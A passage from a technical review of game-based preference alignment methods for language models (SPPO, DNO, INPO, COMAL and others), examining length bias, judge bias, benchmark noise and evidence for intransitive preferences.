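The game's payoffs require that if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time, but some preference models don't guarantee this. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a PairRM-style annotator whose score for A against B need not be the opposite of its score for B against A. Such an annotator is more flexible than a scalar model, but some of that flexibility only allows errors, because when the two scores aren't opposites, at least one must be wrong.

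To save compute, other researchers have trained scalar models on pairwise preferences. *IRPM* (2026) trains a reward model that grades responses individually but learns from groups of preferred and rejected responses. *Think Before You Score* likewise recommends pairwise supervision when training the reward model and individual scores when training the policy. The same approach could test whether any advantage of a pairwise annotator comes from its accuracy or from its ability to represent cyclic preferences. Researchers could fit a scalar model to a pairwise annotator's verdicts on the policy's own responses, refit it each round, and train one policy with each annotator. If the scalar model reproduced the pairwise annotator's verdicts on transitive pairs and the policies still scored differently, cycles would be a much more plausible cause.

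## Response length, the judge and run-to-run noise

Nearly every language-model gain in the previous sections is a difference between two scores from a GPT judge. Longer answers, the judge's biases or chance could each produce such a difference even if the game formulation had no effect, and they affect some comparisons much more than others.

### From the judge's choices to a score

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge reads the tested model's answer and a baseline answer in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it depends heavily on how much the model writes. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

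The length-controlled win rate estimates what the score would be if both answers had the same length. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's choices, which models the probability that the tested model $m$ beats the opponent $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ represents general quality. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and tanh flattens the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of the instruction. To correct a score, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and averages the results.

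Suppose a model's quality term is −0.9, its length coefficient $\phi_m$ is 0.5, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.9 + 0.38)$, or 37%. Without the length term, it is 29%.

The length correction reduces the effect of verbosity but doesn't remove it. GPT-4 Turbo's range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but an older GPT-4's corrected score still rose from 21.6% to 33.8% when the prompt asked for detail instead of brevity. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Each of these ranges is wider than SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the best iterative DPO model.

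The regression also doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so if a model's longer answers win because they contain more of what the user asked for, the length term absorbs that advantage too. It adjusts only for length, so a judge's bias toward lists or a familiar style still affects the score.

The length correction can also be gamed by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping only very good ones of about the opponent's length. The regression then attributes the losses to brevity, and the corrected score was 25.9% when the raw score was only 3.7%. AlpacaEval therefore penalizes large values of $\phi_m$, which lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

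### Lengths in the SPPO experiments

Wu and colleagues report the average number of characters per answer. The table shows the Mistral models after three rounds.

| Model | Average length | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| SPPO | 2,163 | 31.0 | 28.5 |
| SPPO, win rates from the training pair only | 1,961 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues | 2,189 | 23.4 | 22.3 |
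| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 2,736 | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| Iterative IPO | 2,760 | 22.5 | 20.1 |

Length doesn't explain SPPO's lead over Wu and colleagues' own DPO run, because the two models' answers differ in length by only 26 characters on average. The lead is 7.6 points before correcting for length and 6.2 after.

Snorkel's answers are about a quarter longer than SPPO's. The length correction lowers Snorkel's score by 3.8 points and SPPO's by 2.5, and this 1.3-point difference accounts for more than half of SPPO's 2.1-point lead. The correction may be fair, and many users would prefer the shorter answers. But a lead that depends this much on the correction is weak evidence that SPPO's loss is better.

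SPPO's more careful estimate of the win rate also looks less useful once scores are corrected for length. Using all five responses instead of just the training pair added 2.8 points to the raw score but only 0.3 to the corrected score, and it made the average answer about 200 characters longer. A likely reason is that PairRM, the annotator, favours longer responses.

Length isn't enough for a high score, however. The IPO model's answers are as long as those of Snorkel's model, but it scores nearly 8 points lower on the raw measure. SPPO's large gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct came with answers only 9% longer than before.

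### Thirteen DNO runs with similar raw scores

Answers grew much more in the DNO runs by Tsai and colleagues, where the annotator's ratings had no length control. Llama's average rose from 2,237 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, with about 5% of answers at or near the generation limit. Mistral's rose from 1,375 to 2,424, then 5,365, then 7,506. In Mistral's last round, answers grew by 40% while its corrected score against an older GPT-4 fell from 38.7% to 38.2%. Answers still grew when the annotator was changed to Mistral Large, reaching 8,264 characters after a single round.

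Such long answers make the length correction more important and harder to trust. Tsai and colleagues trained 13 versions of the Llama model across their ablations, counting full DNO. The raw win rates against GPT-4o all lie between 38.6% and 43.5%, but the length-controlled scores fall into two groups, with nine runs between 35.0% and 39.0% and four between 43.9% and 46.0%. The group with the higher length-controlled scores has a slightly lower average raw win rate. Four of the runs illustrate this pattern.

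| Llama run | Average length | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 5,324 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| Three samples per prompt instead of five | 2,700 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| No teacher responses | 2,648 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Two-point margin, separate scripts | 2,931 | 42.9 | 37.7 |

The three-sample run and the run without teacher responses have nearly the same average length and raw score, but their corrected scores are 9 points apart. This is possible because the regression estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. For a model that usually writes more than its opponent, the correction lowers the score if its longer answers win more often than its shorter ones. It raises the score if the longer answers tend to lose, perhaps because some ramble until the generation limit cuts them off. The published averages aren't detailed enough to check whether this happened.

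Much of full DNO's apparent advantage in the ablations comes from the correction rather than from the judge's choices. The run with a two-point margin had a higher raw score than full DNO. Against the older GPT-4, removing the teacher's responses, always marking the teacher as the winner, and dropping earlier pairs each raised the raw score but lowered the corrected score by 14 to 19 points.

Reusing earlier pairs has somewhat better support. Dropping those pairs lowered the raw score too, by 3.5 points compared with a run from the same kind of starting checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues caution that they haven't validated the correction for answers as long as full DNO's.

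### What a length penalty does to DPO

DPO lengthens answers even without a game or fresh samples. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two human preference datasets in which the winning responses were only slightly longer than the losing ones, for example 79.6 tokens against 75.7. The DPO models still wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

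The cause seems to be responses that the data don't cover. Park and colleagues treated the policy's log-ratio as a reward and measured how strongly it depended on length. The dependence was weak or absent on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variation on responses that the trained policy generated. Online training lets the annotator rank such responses lower, but an annotator that favors longer responses, as PairRM does, can make them more common instead.

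Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts $\alpha$ times the length from the reward. Working through DPO's derivation with this new reward adds one term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right).$$

The length penalty already accounts for part of the preference when the preferred answer is longer, so the policy needs to change less to fit the label, and it pushes the policy harder when the preferred answer is shorter. Among models with the same average answer length, those trained with the penalty had win rates up to 15–20% higher, even though the GPT-4 judge favors long answers.

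On the dialogue data, DPO without the length penalty reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. With the penalty, it improved steadily for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, a smaller KL divergence and answers about half as long. If a baseline stops improving early, adding a length penalty may therefore help more than changing the loss.

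Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the same idea, a length penalty, to online training. They started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, took labels from a 34-billion-parameter scalar reward model, and reset the reference model every round. The first round used existing responses, and the next two used fresh samples. The penalized run used the same $\beta$ as ordinary iterative DPO and added the length penalty from the second round onward.

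| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The length penalty cut the final model's average answer from about 5,600 characters to 2,045, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. It lowered the raw score by 7.3 points but raised the corrected score by 5.0, Arena-Hard by 2.6 and MT-Bench by 0.6. So one extra term in the loss improved an online DPO baseline by more than twice SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports better results from a modified DPO loss, with answers 10–40% shorter.

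The gain varies by benchmark. Offline DPO still had the best Arena-Hard score in Liu and colleagues' table, and the penalized model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72% to 66%. The per-character penalty in the *RLHF Workflow* recipe had a similarly mixed effect.

Iterative DPO gained 28 corrected points here before any penalty, while SPPO's Mistral model gained 11 from a similar starting score. The much larger reward model probably accounts for most of iterative DPO's gain. Still, ordinary DPO with scalar labels can produce gains as large as those the game-based papers report.

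### When the judge helped with the training

A judge may favour models trained on its answers. To measure this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three teachers judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both teachers' win rates for that student, averaged over the two students in a pair. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it.

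For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 18.4% on AlpacaEval and 28.7% on Arena-Hard. For students of GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias depends on the models involved.

Those students were trained on their teachers' answers. When the teachers only labelled pairs for DPO, the scores fell to 2.7% on AlpacaEval and 7.7% on Arena-Hard. For a model with a 30% win rate, that would be roughly 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points. Training on a teacher's responses is therefore a bigger concern than training on its ratings.

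Much of the bias comes from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small text classifier identified the right student out of three 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traits cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. AlpacaEval's regression has no term for style, so its length correction does not remove this bias.

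The main comparisons differ in how much of this bias they could contain.

| Comparison | Role of GPT-4 models in training | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO and iterative DPO, both with PairRM labels | No direct role in either | Small |
| INPO and iterative DPO with the same annotator | No direct role in either | Small |
| DNO and offline DPO | DNO used GPT-4 Turbo's responses and ratings; offline DPO used GPT-4 ratings of many models' responses | Favours DNO |
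| DNO with and without teacher responses | GPT-4o's responses in one run only, its ratings in both | Favours the run with a teacher |
| DNO with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B as annotator | GPT-4o's ratings in one run only | Favours GPT-4o as annotator |

Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as teacher, annotator, judge and opponent in their runs. GPT-4o's own response won between 23% and 67% of the selected pairs in each round. They acknowledge that part of the measured gain may come from the trained model becoming more like GPT-4o.

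A bias shared by two methods cancels out of their comparison only if it favors their answers equally. SPPO and IPO trained with the same annotator, which favors longer answers, but IPO's answers ended up 600 characters longer than SPPO's. A judge's preference for certain formatting could also favor one method over the other.

Judges also favour their own answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order. This bias matters less when comparing two fine-tuned versions of one small model, since neither is the judge.

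In the most extreme failure, the judge gives a high score to an answer that ignores the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a constructed text that scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench when given as the answer to every prompt. No one has shown that the game-based methods exploit anything similar, and Tsai and colleagues say the same of their own models. The risk is greatest when the annotator and the judge are the same model, because training then rewards any text that the judge wrongly prefers.

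### Which gaps exceed the noise

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 805 prompts, this is 1.6 points at a win rate of 30% and reaches its maximum of 1.76 points at 50%. Tsai and colleagues give a bound of 1.9 points for their raw win rates, slightly above this maximum. AlpacaEval also prints an error for the length-controlled score, at most 0.26 points in their evaluations, but they explain that it measures the fit of the regression. This error is far too small to use for comparing models.

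The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score if the two sets of judgements are independent. At 30%, its standard error is then $\sqrt{2} \times 1.6$, or about 2.3 points. But both models answer the same prompts, so some of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judgements, the standard error is 1.6 points.

Training adds noise of its own, because a second run with a different random seed gives a different model. Most papers here report one run per method. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, which repeated its runs, AlpacaEval scores at the better settings had standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points. Taking 1 point for each method, the standard error of a gap becomes

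$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{2.3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.7,$$

depending on the correlation. A gap then needs to be about 4.2 to 5.3 points to pass the usual 95% test. The length-controlled score has no published sampling error, so the table assumes that it is about as noisy as the raw one.

| Comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled gap | Larger than the noise? |
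|---|---|---|
| SPPO over Snorkel's iterative DPO | 2.1 | No |
| SPPO over Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO | 6.2 | Yes |
| S-SPPO over SPPO | 2.2–2.3 | No |
| DNO over offline DPO, original experiments | 3.1 | No |
| INPO with its KL penalty over INPO without it | 1.0–2.2 | No |
| ONPO over INPO, Llama-3 | 4.4 | Borderline |
| ONPO over INPO, Mistral | 7.5 | Yes |
| INPO over iterative DPO, same reward model | 9.3 | Yes |
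| INPO over iterative DPO, same preference model | 14.1 | Yes |

Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, and its scores varied by about 2 points between repeat runs, so the same calculation gives a threshold of 7 to 8 points. INPO's leads of 10.5 and 8.2 points over iterative DPO exceed it, but SPPO's lead of 2.6 over Snorkel's model does not. MT-Bench is even less precise. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points across its 80 questions, a model's average grade has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

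Small leads can still be evidence if they are consistent. SPPO beat iterative DPO on AlpacaEval in all five comparisons, by an average of 4.3 points. One comparison was against Snorkel's model, and the INPO and ONPO papers each made two, one for each starting model. If the methods were equally good, SPPO would win all five about 3% of the time. SPPO was a baseline in the INPO and ONPO papers, so its own authors' tuning can't explain those four wins. However, the runs may share code and settings, and in the ONPO paper the two methods' labels may have come from different annotators. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's average lead over the same five baselines was only 1.3 points.

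A gap can exceed the noise threshold without showing what caused it. The two iterative DPO runs from Mistral finished 4.1 points apart, and the INPO and *RLHF Workflow* papers scored what seems to be the same untrained model 5.8 points apart. Seeds and prompts probably don't fully explain these gaps. Differences in tuning, judge settings and code could also contribute, and using more test prompts wouldn't remove them.

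Choosing settings by their benchmark scores adds a further bias. If six settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the highest score will, on average, be 1.9 points above the mean by luck. Trying six settings of a method on the test benchmark, but only one of its baseline, therefore gives the method an advantage roughly as large as SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model.

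### The benchmarks in 2026 and human raters

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, from June 2026, reports AlpacaEval 2.0 scores from two judges, as well as Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores. Tsai and colleagues note that their judge, GPT-4o, is no longer a frontier model. The benchmark's published agreement with human votes may not apply to their scores, because they didn't use the standard judge and opponents.

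That agreement is a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models. The models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from early 7-billion-parameter systems scoring below 5% to GPT-4 Turbo at 50%. Ranking such a varied group correctly is much easier than predicting which of two fine-tuned versions of the same Mistral model people would prefer when their scores differ by 2 points.

Human raters could test this directly, but the main SPPO and DNO results here don't include them. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the benchmark for quality, but used GPT-4 because human studies are hard to scale and reproduce. Tsai and colleagues list the lack of a human study among their limitations, since language models supplied both their training signal and their final scores. A blind comparison of SPPO with Snorkel's model, using answers of similar length, would be especially useful because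 it would test SPPO's lead over the stronger baseline without relying on the GPT-4 judge or the length regression.

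## Whether preferences are intransitive and whether game methods then do better

Cyclic preferences were the original reason for the game formulation, so the fairest test of it is a setting where researchers have counted cycles or built them in. If handling cycles is valuable, game-based methods should clearly outperform other methods there.

### Cycles in human judgements

The usual evidence for intransitive preferences comes from psychology. Swamy and colleagues cite Tversky (1969) for cycles in individual people's choices and May (1954) for cycles in the pooled choices of a group, and other game-based papers cite the same two studies. Both studies are decades older than language models, so they don't measure how often people's preferences among a chatbot's answers form cycles.

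Ordinary preference datasets don't help much in detecting intransitive preferences either. Each record has only one winner and one loser, and a cycle needs at least three comparisons among the same responses.

A mathematical argument can make cycles sound inevitable. Suppose three raters each rank three responses, and every ranking is equally likely. Of the 216 possible combinations, 12 produce a majority cycle, which is 1 in 18. (With a very large number of raters, the chance is about 8.8%.) Now take $n$ responses and divide them into separate groups of three. Under the same assumption, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that three raters produce no cycle anywhere is at most

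$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{n/3}.$$

For 300 responses, that is about 0.3%. A language model can give far more than 300 different answers to most prompts, so at least one cycle is practically certain under these assumptions.

But the model assumes that raters have no shared idea of quality. If more than half of them have the same ranking, the majority preference follows that ranking and can't be cyclic. The argument also doesn't show that cycles occur among good responses, and cycles among bad ones are irrelevant to a policy that never produces them.

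### Cycles in language-model judges

The best measurements of intransitivity are of LLM judges rather than people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge compare three models' answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, two at a time. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

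| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, an older GPT-4 | 8.4 | 20.9 |

A judge that compared three answers in pairs and picked each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles at close to that rate. On more than 96% of instructions, changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of its judgments, so most of its cycles are probably noise.

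GPT-4 Turbo's cycles were much rarer, and they were most common when the three models were about equally good. They were also more common when its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Some cycles remained on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

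These rates include near-ties. If A always beats B and B always beats C, a 49% win rate for A over C counts as a failure of transitivity, just as 0% would.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions. The closest thing to a cycle was a small inconsistency in the margins. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. A gap like this can arise without a cycle on any instruction, because Bradley–Terry probabilities averaged over many instructions need not fit a Bradley–Terry model.

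### One policy's own responses

A preference game between language models involves responses that the same policy might give, not answers from three different models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured preference cycles in this setting in *Back to Blackwell*. They sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 held-out prompts, and Qwen3-14B compared them using a checklist written for each prompt. Cycles were frequent when each prompt had enough responses. Judging each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than judging the whole checklist at once, but did not eliminate them.

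They also counted the prompts with no Condorcet winner, meaning that no response beats all the others. This count is more relevant to the game because, when a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that response, even if there are cycles among the rest.

Both counts grow with the number of responses even when a judge has no real preferences. The chances for a judge that decides by coin toss are as follows.

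| Responses per prompt | At least one cycle | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 94% |

Even with a more reliable judge, a large share of prompts can contain cycles when preferences are transitive in almost all groups of three responses. Eight responses contain 56 such groups, so a 5% cycle rate per group gives an average of 2.8 cycles per prompt. *Back to Blackwell* averages five judgements in each order, which reduces noise and makes its cycles more credible than those from single verdicts.

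The evidence has a bigger gap for PairRM, the model that labelled the data for SPPO. Wu and colleagues do not report how often its preferences form cycles, although they justify the method partly by arguing that preferences can be intransitive. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the results of such preference models depend heavily on the order of the responses. Any cycles in PairRM's preferences could partly come from this order dependence.

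### When a cycle is strong enough to matter

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. A policy that always gives the same response loses to its best opponent with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, while the Nash policy loses half the time, so the Nash policy improves the worst case by $\delta$. That improvement is 1 percentage point if each response beats the next 51% of the time, and 20 points if it does so 70% of the time. The rate of cycles is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the Nash policy helps.

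A cyclic component in a fitted model also does not prove that preferences are cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into linear and cyclic parts, and notes that preferences with a cyclic part can still be transitive. For example, suppose the linear part gives A a margin of 1 over B, B a margin of 1 over C, and A a margin of 2 over C, in log-odds. A cyclic part of strength 1 adds 1 to the first two margins and subtracts 1 from the third, making them 2, 2 and 1, so A is still best and C still worst. The preferences become cyclic only if the cyclic part is stronger than 2.

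### Control tasks with built-in cycles

Swamy and colleagues report the clearest win for a game-based method, SPO. They combined three groups of simulated raters, each with transitive preferences over three options, in proportions that made the pooled preferences cyclic. Across a range of proportions, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly. The reward-model baseline typically converged to a single option, far from the minimax winner.

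The baseline also used online data. It could query the raters throughout training and kept updating its reward model, so it was closer to iterative DPO than to offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues stress that such a baseline resembles SPO if the reward model updates often enough, and suggest that iterative DPO might also find the minimax winner on average.

The baseline may have failed because of the comparisons behind its reward, which were the main remaining difference from SPO. In the general setup, the reward model learned from a replay buffer, which stores the policy's earlier behaviour, while SPO compared each new sample with a short queue of recent ones. Stale comparisons can make reward-based updates stop tracking the current opponent, so fresher pairs might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't test this.

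A second task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that could walk in any direction. The preference function divided the plane into slices around a central point, and a run lost to any run that ended in the next slice around. Within a slice, ending further from the centre was better. The minimax winner spreads its finishing points evenly over the slices, at a distance from the centre. Over the course of training, SPO's robot swept out full circles with a radius of about 10.

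That is a success for the average of all the policies, but at any one moment the robot favoured one direction, and a robot that finished one slice ahead would beat it. Exact self-play updates with a constant learning rate produce the same cycling.

SPO's other results varied with the type of preference. With a true reward and no noise, it matched or beat the reward-model baseline. With randomly reversed labels, it did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others, since it had no reward model to average out the errors. It did clearly better on a task that limited the reward in the last quarter of a run. The baseline had difficulty there because its reward model scored individual moments and could not represent a rule about the last quarter, not because the preferences were cyclic. Reward models for language usually score a complete response, so they don't have this limitation.

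### A preference model that can represent cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* takes a different approach and changes the annotator. Its General Preference embedding Model (GPM) represents each response by a vector $v$ instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the preference score is

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = v_i^{(1)}v_j^{(2)} - v_i^{(2)}v_j^{(1)},$$

up to a choice of sign, and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that $y_i$ wins. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to one.

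If the vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from one to the other. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on a circle, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which one coordinate is the reward and the other is constant, because the formula then reduces to a difference in rewards. Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates. GPM also needs only one pass per response, whereas a model that reads responses in pairs needs one pass per pair.

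*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that GPM reached near-perfect accuracy on data with cyclic preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This result, which is expected from the mathematics, shows that GPM can learn a cycle when the data contain one, but not that a policy trained with GPM performs better.

To train the policy, the paper proposes General Preference Optimization, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as an iterative scheme in the style of SPPO. Models trained this way scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards. As with INPO, the difference could come from the annotator's form or its accuracy.

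### Separating the transitive and cyclic parts

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in GPM. Three vectors spread evenly round a circle can represent a cycle, but no fourth vector on that circle can beat all three. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds a scalar reward to GPM's score:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \big(r(y_i)-r(y_j)\big) + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

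Here $W$ is a fixed matrix that makes the second term change sign when the responses swap places.

The experiment used artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models' accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as they learned to recognize the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned faster than GPM and ended with higher accuracy.

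The model can already choose the best policy at the 75% stage, when it gets the three comparisons with the dominant response right and guesses the other three. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives the dominant response, so learning the cycle among the other responses raises accuracy to 100% without changing the best policy.

On RewardBench 2, which uses realistic prompts, the ability to represent cycles made little difference by itself. Among preference models built on Gemma-2B, the Bradley–Terry version scored 55.9%, two versions of GPM scored 55.3% and 56.4%, and the better HRC version scored 57.6%. Among those built on Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley–Terry scored 70.1%, the two GPM versions scored 70.1% and 69.7%, and the better HRC version scored 71.0%.

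Huang and colleagues then trained policies with SPPO on labels from each kind of preference model, so the Bradley–Terry baseline used the same game-based loss and the same kind of online data as the others. With the Gemma-based preference models, the final Arena-Hard scores were 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, 42.1% for GPM, and 46.8% for the full method, which combines HRC with a modified SPPO called DSPPO. With a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, the full method reached 52.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO. None of these gaps clearly exceeds the noise expected between single runs.

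In round $t$, DSPPO multiplies the scalar part of the score by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$.

| Round | Weight on the scalar part | Weight on the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The cyclic part has no weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight even in the third. Yet this schedule scored 1.75 points higher on AlpacaEval than using HRC's full preferences in every round. The difference is small, but it is evidence against cycles as the source of the gain.

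Even the "cyclic" part may not be purely cyclic. The separation requires the vectors to average to zero. If they don't, the second term favours some responses regardless of the opponent, so it partly acts as a second reward. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the vectors may carry some transitive information.

### When the cyclic part is small

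Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyze how much a game should add when preferences are nearly transitive. They study a sequence of KL-penalized best replies, each to the policy from the previous step. The first step approximately matches RLHF with a reward equal to each response's average advantage over the original model's responses. The second step adds a correction for the part of the preferences that this reward cannot express. To a first approximation, the correction is the same at every later step, so most of the benefit should come within two steps.

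This fits the SPPO experiments, where the methods were within about a point of each other after the first round and separated later. But the theory compares the game with RLHF on a fixed reward, whereas iterative DPO refits its implicit reward each round and can make at least some of the same correction.

The correction can also arise without cycles. Koriyama and Liang note that even if Bradley–Terry preferences hold exactly, a small remainder appears when the payoff is the win rate, because win rates are a nonlinear function of the scores. This remainder is another form of the difference between maximizing a score and maximizing a win rate.

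### COMAL and the last policy

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that SPO's circling robot illustrates. COMAL solves the KL-penalized game that INPO targets, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each solution is at least as close to the Nash policy of the original game as the one before it. In a synthetic game with three options, COMAL was the only method tested whose last policy converged to that Nash policy.

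The proof assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model could produce. This holds for a pure three-way cycle, but fails if any possible response loses to the Nash policy. A language model can always produce nonsense, so the assumption is unlikely to hold in practice.

How much does the KL penalty cost a method like INPO? If $\pi_\tau$ is the Nash policy of the penalized game, the equilibrium condition gives

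$$P(\pi \succ \pi_\tau) \le \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

for any opponent $\pi$. With INPO's setting of $\tau = 1/600$, an opponent at a KL divergence of 30 can win at most 55% of the time. For an opponent at a divergence of 300 or more, the bound is useless, and a policy that always gives one particular long response can easily be that far away. The original game's guarantee covers such opponents and the penalized one doesn't, but it is unclear whether they matter in practice.

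Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also trained Qwen2-1.5B on UltraFeedback for up to 42 rounds, much longer than most of the runs discussed so far. COMAL beat DPO, iterative IPO and INPO more than half the time in direct comparisons. Iterative IPO and INPO are both online and game-based, so those two results compare ways of solving the game. The paper lists DPO separately from its iterative baselines, so the DPO comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game either. A comparison with iterative DPO would be more informative.

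### Cycles from several objectives

A judge can have cyclic preferences even if it ranks responses consistently on each criterion. If it prefers whichever response wins on more of accuracy, clarity and brevity, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a majority vote over three people's rankings can. *Back to Blackwell* cites Tversky for the idea that combining several objectives is a common cause of intransitivity.

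Its algorithm, PROSPER, therefore keeps the objectives separate. For each prompt, it finds the checklist item on which the policy does worst against an adversarial opponent, then trains the policy to do better on that item. The opponent is the reference policy reweighted towards responses that beat the current policy, with a KL penalty that limits how far it can move from the reference. This opponent has an exact formula, so PROSPER doesn't have to train a second model.

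The main baseline, RLCF, has a judge score each response separately on every checklist item and combines the scores into one reward with fixed weights. The researchers re-implemented it in the same training pipeline with the same policy optimizer, and also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-5-mini as judge.

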